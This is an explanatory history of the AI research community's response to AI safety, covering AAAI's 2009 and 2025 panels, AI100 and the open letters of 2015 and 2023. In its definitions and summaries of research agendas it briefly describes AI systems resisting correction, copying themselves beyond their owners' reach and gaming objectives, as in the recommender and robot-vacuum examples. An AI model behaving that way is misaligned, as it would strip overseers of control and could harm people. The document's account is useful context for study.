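# How the AI research community and its professional societies responded to AI safety as a research priority

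## What was asked of AI researchers, and who could answer for them

In January 2015 the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young non-profit, for research on keeping artificial intelligence beneficial. Thomas Dietterich was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He welcomed the donation as a very important step and said the risks of AI were getting some long-overdue attention.

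Since 2008, philosophers, donors and some prominent AI researchers have repeatedly asked the field to treat the safety of AI systems as a research priority. No single person or body could answer for the field. A new subject has legitimacy when the field's members and institutions accept it as proper research that deserves posts, venues and money, and they give or withhold that acceptance through many separate decisions. Donors watch those decisions. As Siegel (2015) reported in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, Musk explained his gift by pointing to "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

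### The vocabulary of the request

AI safety research aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than to make them more capable. For example, an engineer is doing safety research when they work out why a self-driving car misses pedestrians at dusk and make the car brake when detection is uncertain. The boundary is blurry because better pedestrian detection also makes the car more capable, and researchers disagree about where to draw it.

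Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Suppose a video site sets its recommendation software to maximise viewing time, and the software learns to recommend conspiracy theories because they keep people watching. The software has met its objective in a way nobody wanted. In its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) called the difficulty of specifying objectives the "King Midas problem", after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

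Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, a company might try to shut down a faulty software agent and find that it has copied itself to computers the company cannot reach. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of control over the future. Losing control of one company's agent would not be that severe, but permanently losing control of a system that ran the world's power grids, factories and armies would be.

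The argument connecting these terms is that people find it hard to write down exactly what they want, so a very capable system may well end up with an objective that differs from theirs. Staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any objective, so such a system would have reason to resist correction, and if it were more capable than people, it might succeed. AAAI traced the worry to the mathematician Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951, "We should have to expect the machines to take control."

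Two further ideas, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion, made the argument sound stranger. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid feedback loop in which AI systems design ever more capable AI systems, so that superintelligence might arrive with little warning. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in the 1960s. A researcher could accept everything about the self-driving car and still consider both ideas science fiction.

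AI ethics research deals with harms such as discrimination, surveillance and unfair treatment, and with who is responsible for them. A typical example is a study of whether courts' risk-scoring software treats some defendants unfairly. The field overlaps with safety research, and relations between the two groups of researchers have been tense.

### Two definitions, two counts

Support for AI safety research depends heavily on how the term is defined. The narrow definition covers work to prevent catastrophe from very capable AI, while the broad one includes any work that makes AI reliable. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy used something close to the narrow definition, describing risks from deliberate misuse or catastrophic accidents that could emerge as AI systems grow more capable.

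Dietterich, the president of AAAI, leaned towards the broad one. Oregon State University, where he taught, put out a news release about Musk's gift, in which he said that the biggest risk was that complex algorithms "may not always work". He wanted systems that stay safe even when their AI components make errors, and he suggested cyber attacks as a good place to begin. He praised the donation wholeheartedly, but he did not share the fear of many people behind it that machines would become self-aware and try to exterminate humanity, which he considered more science fiction than scientific fact.

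The two counts differ greatly. AAAI's 2025 report, written by a panel of 24 researchers, has a chapter on factuality (whether a system refrains from false statements), which describes improving factuality in language models as arguably the biggest area of AI research. If safety includes making chatbots invent fewer facts, it is arguably already the largest subject in the field, but the narrow definition excludes most of that work.

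Survey figures are ambiguous in the same way. AAAI also polled its community for the report and received 475 responses. Of those who answered on "ethics, safety, and value alignment", 67.5% called the topic relevant or very relevant to their own research. Respondents chose which topics to answer on, and probably only about 160 chose this one, since most of its percentages are whole multiples of 1/160. They were presumably the more interested ones. They most often named misinformation (75%), privacy (58.75%) and responsibility (49.38%) as the most pressing ethical challenges. The 67.5% gives almost no indication of how many AI researchers work on, or worry about, losing control of a machine.

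### Who makes up the community

A professional society is a membership body of researchers that runs conferences and journals, gives awards and speaks for its field. AAAI is the society whose scope comes closest to covering all of AI. In its *AI Action Plan RFI Response*, submitted to the US government in March 2025, AAAI reported over 8,000 members across universities, government and industry.

In the 1970s AI researchers met mainly in SIGART, a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the general society for computer scientists. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, quotes the objections of SIGART's chair, Lee Erman. He said the group needed ACM's approval for its budgets, new publications and conferences, while a national scientific organisation "needs far more independence". AI researchers founded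 AAAI as a separate society in 1979, and it gradually replaced SIGART as the centre of the field.

ACM still had considerable influence. It gives the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and publishes a model curriculum for computer science degrees with the Computer Society of the IEEE (the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers). Haigh noted in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that AAAI has joined them as a third partner in the latest revision. IJCAI, the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence, is an organisation built around one international meeting. It long coordinated with AAAI, which held no conference of its own in 1981 or 1985 because IJCAI was meeting in North America.

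Those two meetings once brought most of the field together. By the early 2010s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, AI researchers had spread across about a dozen specialised conferences. Meanwhile, researchers revived neural networks, the technology behind today's leading systems, largely outside the old centres of AI and under the name of machine learning. The main machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each has its own board and is independent of the older societies, so a resolution by AAAI would not bind any of them. Many of the people who build the most capable models have also had little reason to care about AAAI's positions.

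Among employers, university departments decide whom to hire and what to teach, while company laboratories own most of the computing power. AAAI observed in 2025 that more and more AI researchers work in companies and that universities do not develop the leading models. In its own survey, 67% of respondents came from universities and 19% from corporate research, so the society hears more from university researchers, who have less computing power, than from company researchers.

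### What a society can do, and what it cannot

The easiest thing a professional society can do for a subject is draw attention to it. Its president can commission a panel, as AAAI's did in 2008, when a group of senior researchers was asked to examine the long-term future of AI, including concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". The society can then present the results to the field. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists an hour-long session for that panel at the conference in Pasadena. A society can also issue statements, open a conference track for papers on a new subject, and create an award for work in it. Tracks and awards probably matter more than they seem to, because hiring committees count publications and honours. A society can also recommend what students should learn, though Haigh cautioned that universities have followed the model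 curricula unevenly.

AAAI can also lobby. In the March 2025 submission, it asked the US government to increase funding for the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tests AI systems and writes guidelines, and to expand the institute's workforce by 10% a year. AAAI based its case on security and standards, promised that safeguards would speed up innovation, and did not mention extinction.

Most of the submission concerned foundational research, which addresses basic questions with no product in view and usually takes years to produce useful results. AAAI gave the examples of neural networks, which US military agencies supported research on in the mid-1980s, and reinforcement learning (training by reward), which they supported a little earlier. Both became useful only decades later, when computers were fast enough. Such research needs sustained funding from a standing programme, whereas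 a donation like Musk's is a single gift.

AAAI was asking for such money because it has little of its own to give. It pointed to $140 million that the first Trump administration had awarded to seven national AI research institutes, far more than a society of 8,000 members could raise from dues. It also cannot tell its members what to work on. Professors choose topics based on grants and curiosity, while company scientists work on what their employers want. Even AAAI's panels have limited authority, and the 2025 report carries a notice that its findings are the opinions of the panel members and not of their institutions or companies. So when a society's president calls safety important, he commits nobody's time or budget, though the remark is evidence of what a respected researcher thinks and what he expects colleagues to tolerate.

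### The AI winters and the habit of caution

Researchers also had a professional reason to avoid the subject. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) described AI winters as periods when research funding dries up, companies stop investing and scientists keep the term "AI" out of their proposals. They follow booms in which the field has promised too much.

The promises had started by 1960, when Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, declared that within "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to replace people in any function in an organisation. Many accounts, including Senator's, date a first AI winter to the mid-1970s, after a British government adviser, James Lighthill, wrote a damning report on the field in 1973. Haigh disputes this. Elite laboratories did face tighter conditions on their funding, but SIGART's membership nearly tripled from 1,241 in 1973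 to 3,500 in 1978, which would be unusual for a field in collapse.

Nobody disputes that an AI winter began in the late 1980s. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. One configured orders for the computer maker DEC, which claimed that this and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, and few other companies could afford anything similar. The market for expert systems shrank. DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Grants became harder to win, which hurt graduate students and young researchers most, and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. No Turing Award went to work in AI between 1995 and 2010.

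At AAAI's 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale University opened a panel discussion (published as *The Dark Ages of AI*; McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) by imagining a backlash so severe that everyone would rename their projects. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter", a play on nuclear winter. He thought it unlikely, and proposed "disciplining ourselves and educating the public" as the remedy.

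At the same session, the journalist Mitchell Waldrop said the public's fears of computers were as strong as its hopes. People feared losing their jobs and their privacy and becoming helplessly dependent on machines. He said the AI community ought to take some kind of position on these fears, as physicists did on arms control, a request that would come up again decades later. Roger Schank, also of Yale, replied that what the press and the public believed made no difference. He was afraid of disappointed executives complaining to the Secretary of Defense.

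The main lesson researchers kept from the AI winter was McDermott's, that they should be careful about their claims, and Senator still puts it first in 2026. According to AAAI, the community learned to avoid speculating about the future at all, and outsiders such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom took over that role. The lesson discouraged warnings as well as promises, because anyone who warns that machines may take control is also predicting that somebody will build machines able to do it. To a researcher who had lived through the 1990s, that prediction sounded like the old hype. Bart Selman of Cornell University, who co-chaired AAAI's 2008–09 panel, recalled in his slides for a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, that warnings of risk had then come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist.

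It is hard to establish how much of this reticence the winters caused. The evidence is mostly recollection, and much of it traces back to the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who co-chaired the ethics and safety chapter of AAAI's 2025 report. He had already written in 2016, in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence*, that the AI community generally avoids speculation. That essay also points to a more ordinary cause, which is that AI researchers earn their peers' respect through technical progress, such as a better algorithm for an established problem, and very little work at the major conferences is philosophical. Even a young scientist in 2008 who did not remember the expert systems crash would have found few rewards in writing about superintelligence.

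Fear of another AI winter can also be a reason to support safety research. Senator warned that companies racing each other might deploy AI without understanding its risks and cause a disaster, which would almost certainly lead to heavy regulation and a collapse in research funding.

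## Expert panels: AAAI's studies of 2008–09 and 2025

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008, when he was president of AAAI. AAAI did not convene another panel on the direction of the field until 2024, when a later president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, started a study of the future of AI research. Such studies seem to depend on who is president. Apart from these two, AAAI's website lists only two past policy reports, from 1994 and 1995.

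### Horvitz's panel

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, all prominent in machine learning or robotics, and Thomas Dietterich, who would welcome Musk's donation six years later. It does not list Nick Bostrom, who had been writing about superintelligence for a decade, or Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the "technological singularity", a supposed point at which machine intelligence transforms civilisation. AI researchers were therefore assessing these ideas without their best-known proponents.

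The members divided into three subgroups. One dealt with the pace of AI and fears of losing control of it, one with problems likely to arise soon, and one with ethics and law. They talked by email and phone for several months and then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, the new technique of splicing genetic material from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman chose the place partly for that association and partly because, they wrote, it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They hoped to produce a report as crisp and readable as the biologists'.

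They limited the comparison. The biologists had faced an urgent problem, since researchers had only recently learned to modify genes and had just been through a moratorium on the work. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panel members thought the urgency about AI came from non-experts, and the chairs cited Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name.

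### What the panel concluded in 2009

In August 2009 AAAI published an interim report by the two chairs. The subgroup on pace and control had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, and the chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup thought the public, futurists and science-fiction writers dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the ordinary opportunities and difficulties of using AI. It advised AI researchers to tell people outside the field that these outcomes were unlikely, to explain why scientists were comfortable, and to turn attention back to shorter-term problems people could act on.

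The same subgroup nevertheless wanted more research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verification means showing, ideally by mathematical proof, that a system will stay within stated limits. An engineer might prove that a program controlling a radiation machine can never deliver more than a certain dose. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly, distinguish its possible forms and work out how likely each one was.

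The panel therefore plainly supported AI safety research in the broad sense. Support for research in the narrow sense came from "some panelists" who wanted the idea of an intelligence explosion clarified, while the panel as a whole thought the danger remote.

The other subgroups were less dismissive of the worries they examined. The subgroup on near-term problems discussed how a machine should hand control back to a person, and how it might explain its reasoning and uncertainty. It also asked what criminals and hostile governments could do with AI. The chairs knew of no such attacks yet, but they described malicious software that would learn about a person or an organisation over a long period and then act in secret. They recommended starting defensive research before there was evidence of such crimes. The subgroup on ethics and law considered who should pay when an autonomous system causes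 costly damage that nobody foresaw, and what happens to people when machines appear to care about them without feeling anything. It wanted ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars involved.

The panel was thus willing to prepare for clever malware that did not yet exist. It did not treat losing control of AI the same way, presumably because malware was already familiar, unlike superintelligent machines.

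### The missing final report

Horvitz and Selman said in August 2009 that the final report had "not yet been issued". AAAI appears never to have issued it. Its page on the study lists the participants and includes two news stories and a group photograph from Asilomar, but no final report. Horvitz did not cite one when he wrote about the panel in 2014.

The interim report is only a few pages long. The chairs recorded that researchers were sceptical of an intelligence explosion and recommended sharing the rationale, but they did not explain it. At least one reader who took the intelligence explosion seriously later complained of finding nothing that justified the panel's position. The complaint was fair, because the closest the report comes to an argument is the remark that progress had been slow. That is a reason to expect powerful AI later, not a reason to think people could control it.

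In July 2009, before the interim report came out, the New York Times covered the study under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which is nearly the opposite of what the panel concluded.

About five years later, in the slides for his talk on the intelligence explosion, Selman summed up the mood of 2009 as favouring "careful study but no high urgency for immediate action". He said that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. For half a century, researchers had developed methods for planning, search and reasoning on the assumption that information about the machine's surroundings would come from some other source. Selman's example was Stanley, the self-driving car that Thrun's team built in 2005, which he said drove around "blind". Once computers could recognise objects and speech, researchers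 could connect the older methods to the real world.

He added other causes. Neural networks finally had the data and computing power they needed, several orders of magnitude more than in the mid-1980s, and Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing on a scale the field had never seen. Selman noted in passing that nobody had predicted the success of neural networks and that many researchers had abandoned them. This casts some doubt on the 2009 panel, whose authority rested on its members' knowledge of where AI was going.

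None of Selman's reasons concerns the argument that people might lose control of a very capable machine, which was already available in 2009. Over the next five years, researchers changed their view of how soon it might matter. Selman's account suggests that much of the earlier scepticism had been about timing, though he was one co-chair describing his colleagues' opinions and gave no figure more exact than "a good fraction".

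Selman did not think the new mood had produced a plan. The biologists of 1975 had been able to contain their experiments physically and ban some of them, but AI offered few such options. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, were already in use or were needed for self-driving cars. He considered it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor them as they run. The provable limits were close to what his panel had recommended in 2009.

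### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz concluded from the panel that a single study could not settle its questions. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he explained that he wanted a programme that would last a century and build up an archive. He thought a university would make the most stable host, approached Stanford in early 2014, and had its agreement by June. A standing committee with rotating members runs the study, known as AI100. Every five years the committee recruits a panel of experts, who spend a year assessing how AI is developing and affecting people and then publish a report.

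Horvitz proposed 18 topics, including privacy, warfare, the philosophy of mind, and the loss of control of AI systems. On the last of these, he asked whether it could happen, how, and what research would help people understand or prevent a dangerous superintelligence. This went further than his panel had five years earlier, when it asked for such research only in part. But he still framed the subject largely as a matter of public fear: "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted." A study might calm people by showing that the feared outcomes could not happen, or it might show how to make them less likely. Elsewhere in the memo he worried that premature anxiety could slow or shut down valuable AI research, and he expected the harm from delay in fields such as healthcare to keep outweighing the concerns some people had raised.

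The study panels' conclusions have shifted a good deal since then. The first, chaired by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, another member of Horvitz's panel, reported in 2016 that it had found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. In 2021 the second panel described a turning point at which people had to attend to AI's everyday uses and to its abuse, according to Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils*. (HAI is the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which administers AI100.)

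The third report appeared on 10 November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists all 12 of its main conclusions, including that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Dietterich had used almost the same words in 2015 to set such risks aside. The panel also called cybersecurity a major area of risk for the abuse of AI, and possibly one in which powerful AI systems might themselves cause harm. Horvitz's panel had correctly identified the first of these risks 17 years earlier.

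Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 2026 panel. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) announced that in a talk at Stanford that month he would ask why the field's insiders had underestimated how far they could get by scaling up the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The same question could be put to the researchers of 2009. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quoted the panel's warning that "This report will be out of date by the time you read it". A five-year cycle suits a study meant to last a century, but ChatGPT appeared and reached hundreds of millions of people between the second report and the third.

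AI100 has lasted longer than the original panel. Its standing committee is now chaired by Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, who was at Asilomar in 2009. The widely used AI Index, a yearly collection of data on the field, began as an idea within AI100. AI100 assesses research but does not fund it.

### Rossi's panel and its chapter on safety

Rossi asked a much broader question than Horvitz had. She wanted to describe where AI research as a whole was heading, at a time when its methods, workplaces and public profile were changing quickly. She picked 24 experienced researchers to join her on a panel of 25, and 15 other specialists helped with particular chapters. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly through monthly calls, and met in person for a full day in January 2025. They also surveyed AAAI's community. Rossi announced the result at the society's 2025 conference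 (Smith 2025, *Report on the future of AI research*), and AAAI published it that March.

The 2025 report has 17 chapters, one of them on ethics and safety. Most of the panel members taught at universities, and the rest came from IBM, Microsoft, Sony and the research institute SRI. None listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an affiliation, although those companies were building many of the systems under discussion. The additional contributors included people from Google, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia.

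Rossi gave the chapter on ethics and safety to Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the field's standard textbook and had long argued that AI should be safe by design. The two drew three main conclusions:

- Rapid progress has made the ethical and safety risks of AI more urgent and more interconnected, and people currently lack the technical and regulatory means to deal with them.
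- Cybercrime using AI and autonomous weapons need immediate attention, as do the ethical implications of new AI techniques.
- Dealing with these problems will take collaboration across disciplines, continuous oversight and clearer responsibility in AI development.

Conitzer and Russell rejected the idea that ethics is about present harms and safety about future ones. They pointed out that AI can already be unsafe, and that building a system with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be morally wrong. They traced the split partly to the field's old dislike of speculation, and argued that some of the speculation had since come true. They gave the example of training language models with plain English instructions, such as to prefer the answer that sounds most like a peaceful, ethical and wise person. They wrote that most AI researchers would have laughed at this idea five years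 earlier.

Although current alignment methods worked, AAAI's 2025 panel called them "extremely brittle" and doubted whether any of them was the right approach. Older problems were also getting worse. Scammers were using AI to change their faces during video calls with victims. Researchers had taken a system designed to avoid toxic molecules, flipped a sign in its objective, and obtained highly toxic ones.

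Much of the chapter consists of open questions. Several are about control, including what a failsafe AI would be and what early signs might show that systems were escaping human control. Others are about whose wishes an aligned system should follow. Conitzer and Russell asked how such a system could consider everybody's interests, including those of people not yet born, and how to stop it from manipulating people into wanting things that are easier to provide. They also asked whether AI research should go through ethics review, as experiments on human subjects do, for instance when a company trains a model on the whole web or aims a chatbot at children.

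The 2009 panel had recommended verification without much qualification, but it had since become harder. Conitzer and Russell wondered whether formally proving that a system is safe might be "hopeless in the age of neural networks". Engineers can check the rules they wrote for a conventional program, but a neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training. Even defining "safe" mathematically is hard for a system that can discuss anything.

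In the 2025 report's chapter on reasoning, Christian Bessiere, Holger Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati saw considerable promise for AI safety in combining machine learning with formal reasoning. They noted that researchers already use formal methods to check whether small changes to an input can fool a neural network. Alan Mackworth, who had also served on Horvitz's panel, asked how to prove that a robot will almost always reach its goals without breaking safety constraints. Karen Myers of SRI wrote that modern systems are too general to test exhaustively and that developers need ways to evaluate the safety of AI agents that act in the world.

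It was also unclear who should do this work. Conitzer and Russell thought universities had a natural role because they have no duty to shareholders. But universities can't afford to build the leading models, so the two asked whether academics needed far larger computing budgets, and whether partnerships with companies would create too great a conflict of interest. Rossi adds in her introduction that researchers' move into companies raises questions about how universities keep students and recruit professors. She thought the problem serious enough to give the role of academia its own chapter.

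The survey also had a chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches human ability in all areas. A president of AAAI could now treat AGI as an ordinary research topic. The chapter's contributors included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Peter Norvig of Google, Russell's co-author.

### After the 2025 report

AAAI promoted the report more actively than it had the interim findings of 2009. It produced a webinar series of 14 lectures, listed as *The Future of AI Research*, and a series of video discussions. Rossi moderated the first discussion, released in December 2025, in which Hoos, Horvitz and Russell discussed AGI. *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) announced the second, on the gap between how people perceive AI and what it can do. Dietterich, Stone and the roboticist Rodney Brooks took part, along with Gary Marcus of New York University,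 a well-known critic of claims about language models who had not been on the report's panel.

The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which develops research agendas for American computer science, held discussions on the same theme with AAAI Fellows during and after the society's 2025 conference. CCC presented its *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) as a complement to Rossi's study.

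### The two panels side by side

| | 2008–09 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned by | Eric Horvitz, AAAI president | Francesca Rossi, AAAI president |
| Subject | AI's long-term effects on society | The direction of AI research |
| Panel | 25 researchers | 25 researchers and 15 contributors |
| Deliberation | Email, phone and two days at Asilomar | Monthly calls and one full day in person |
| Views from the wider field | No published survey | Survey with 475 responses |
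| Published | Short interim report | Report of 17 chapters |
| On losing control of AI | Sceptical overall | A risk that needs research |
| On urgency | Problems worth studying in good time | Risks already outrunning the means to manage them |

Seven people served on both panels: Dietterich, Horvitz, Mackworth, Selman, Stone, Oren Etzioni and Milind Tambe. The two documents don't establish that these seven changed their minds, because the 2009 chairs described the overall view of their panel, whereas in 2025 Conitzer and Russell wrote a chapter under their own names. Rossi must have known roughly what Russell would say when she chose him, and the other members discussed and commented on the chapters, so they at least let this one stand. That is good evidence that the subject had become respectable, but weaker evidence that 25 researchers shared Conitzer and Russell's level of concern.

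Horvitz's panel assigned loss of control, near-term problems and ethics to separate subgroups, which allowed it to play down loss of control while taking the other two seriously. Conitzer and Russell treated all three together and argued that they were growing more connected. For example, when an AI agent breaks into computers, the problem is cybercrime if a person sent it and loss of control if nobody did.

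The 2009 chairs called for investment in several areas, and Conitzer and Russell listed dozens of questions, but none of them said how much money the work would take or who should provide it.

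## Open letters and official statements

The members of Horvitz's panel had at least discussed what went into its report, whereas an open letter can collect thousands of signatures within weeks from people who have never met. Typically a few people write the text, show it privately to some well-known researchers, and publish it with those researchers' names and job titles at the top. Journalists then report the names. By the time others sign, the letter already looks respectable, and few of them have any chance to change the wording.

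A signed open letter can correct researchers' mistaken beliefs about what their colleagues think. Suppose half the members of a department worry about losing control of AI, but each thinks nobody else does because nobody brings it up. A list of signatories shows them that others share their worry, and that their colleagues know this too. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction, partly to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously.

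Collecting signatures can make agreement look wider than it is. Nobody publishes a list of the people who declined to sign, so a thousand signatures could come from most of a field or from a small part of it. Vague wording attracts people who agree on little else. Readers may also mistake the personal signature of a society's president for the society's endorsement.

### The letter from Puerto Rico

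The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped pay for it. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee of 11, including Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired AAAI's panel of 2008–09, as well as Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi and the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. The organisers kept journalists out, and nobody could share another participant's remarks without permission.

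The sessions covered economics, law, and how and when anyone might build human-level AI. Selman, Tallinn, Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom spoke at a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to work on the dangers of superintelligence, sat on the discussion panel. Bostrom, who had not been at the 2009 Asilomar meeting, was now debating these ideas with Selman, who had co-chaired it.

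Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015) reported that an open letter circulated at the conference. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced the letter on 11 January, and its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories. Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) listed more than a dozen news outlets that covered the letter, including the BBC and the Financial Times. The letter eventually received 11,251 signatures.

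The first few dozen signatories are much better evidence of the field's opinion than the thousands of later ones, who included filmmakers, students and futurists. Russell signed first, followed by Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman, Rossi and the DeepMind founders. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, signed soon after. At least six members of Horvitz's panel also signed.

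Several of the early signatories held office in professional societies. Dietterich listed himself as president of AAAI, Rossi as president of IJCAI, and Michael Wooldridge as chair of the European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence, but they all signed as individuals. AAAI printed the text in its magazine that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), but as a letter to the editor.

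### What signing committed them to

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) devotes most of its four paragraphs to the progress of AI and its possible benefits, such as ending disease and poverty. The signatories then recommend more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They call this research important and timely, and say there are concrete directions to pursue.

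The letter does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "danger". Its nearest equivalent is "potential pitfalls", though Musk cited researchers' support for "AI safety" a few days later. The signatories gave no opinion on whether AI might escape human control. They did not say how much research they wanted, who should fund it or what other work should stop to make room for it, and none of them promised to do any.

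*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016), the document attached to the letter, gave more detail. Russell wrote it with Max Tegmark of MIT, who was FLI's president, and the Oxford researcher Daniel Dewey, and Dietterich, Horvitz, Rossi and Selman were among those who commented on it. It divides the work into short-term and long-term priorities. The first of the three short-term headings, economics, covers forecasting which jobs AI would automate and developing policies for the people who lost them. The second, law and ethics, covers autonomous weapons, privacy and liability. For example, if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, the manufacturers might face 20,000 lawsuits and get no credit for the lives saved.

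The third heading, computer science, covers four problems:

- **Verification** is the proof of stated properties that Horvitz's panel had also wanted, or in the authors' words, "Did I build the system right?"
- **Validity** concerns systems that meet their stated requirements and still do something unwanted: "Did I build the right system?"
- **Security** means keeping unauthorised people from manipulating a system.
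- **Control** means that people can still correct a system once it is running: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

The difference between the first two matters because a proof can create false confidence. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the theorem is correct, the system may cause harm because φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues used the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely. This behaviour meets the requirement, and no proof would reveal the mistake because nobody has formally defined a desirable result.

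The long-term half of the paper used the same four headings for systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Verification now had to cover programs that rewrite themselves. Ideally, such a program would prove that its successor reasons reliably, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes this difficult. A sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot straightforwardly prove the consistency of a similar system. Under validity, the paper suggested that machines might infer people's values from their behaviour, since writing even existing law into a machine's objective was far beyond anyone's ability. Security included building "containers" for systems that might misbehave. Control included research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist being switched off or given a new task.

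Russell and colleagues argued that this half deserved a modest investment in research even if such systems were unlikely, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. Researchers disagreed widely about whether anyone would build the systems soon, but few would confidently call the chance negligible. They cited Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

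The argument is reasonable but establishes little. Experts can underestimate a technology, as Rutherford did, but they can also overestimate one just as badly, as Herbert Simon did in his 1960 forecast. An insurer also promises a known sum, whereas nobody in 2015 could tell whether research on hypothetical machines would help with real ones. And a sceptic could agree to a "modest" investment but mean only a single grant.

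The long-term priorities also applied only if there was a non-negligible chance of success in the foreseeable future, so a signatory who doubted this could support the first half of the document and ignore the second. Even supporters of the letter did not think the matter urgent by today's standards. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who directed the Cambridge centre that had helped to fund the conference, called the letter a possible turning point. He also wrote that human-level AI was "decades away at least" according to most experts, and possibly centuries.

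The 2015 letter is therefore weak evidence that AI researchers feared losing control of AI, but better evidence that the concern had become legitimate. In 2009 a subgroup of Horvitz's panel had advised researchers to tell the public that loss of control was unlikely. By 2015 the presidents of two major AI organisations were willing to sign the same letter as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, with an attachment that discussed superintelligence. Russell and colleagues still felt they had to deny that their agenda was "anti-AI".

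### Three texts from 2023

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. In April, 19 people who had led the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) or were about to lead it wrote a separate letter, which AAAI published on its website. The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on 30 May.

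| | Pause letter | AAAI presidents' letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by | FLI | 19 current, former and incoming presidents | Center for AI Safety |
| Addressed to | AI companies, then governments | AAAI, researchers, governments and companies | Nobody in particular |
| Main request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Expand work on safety, reliability and ethics | Make the risk of extinction a global priority |
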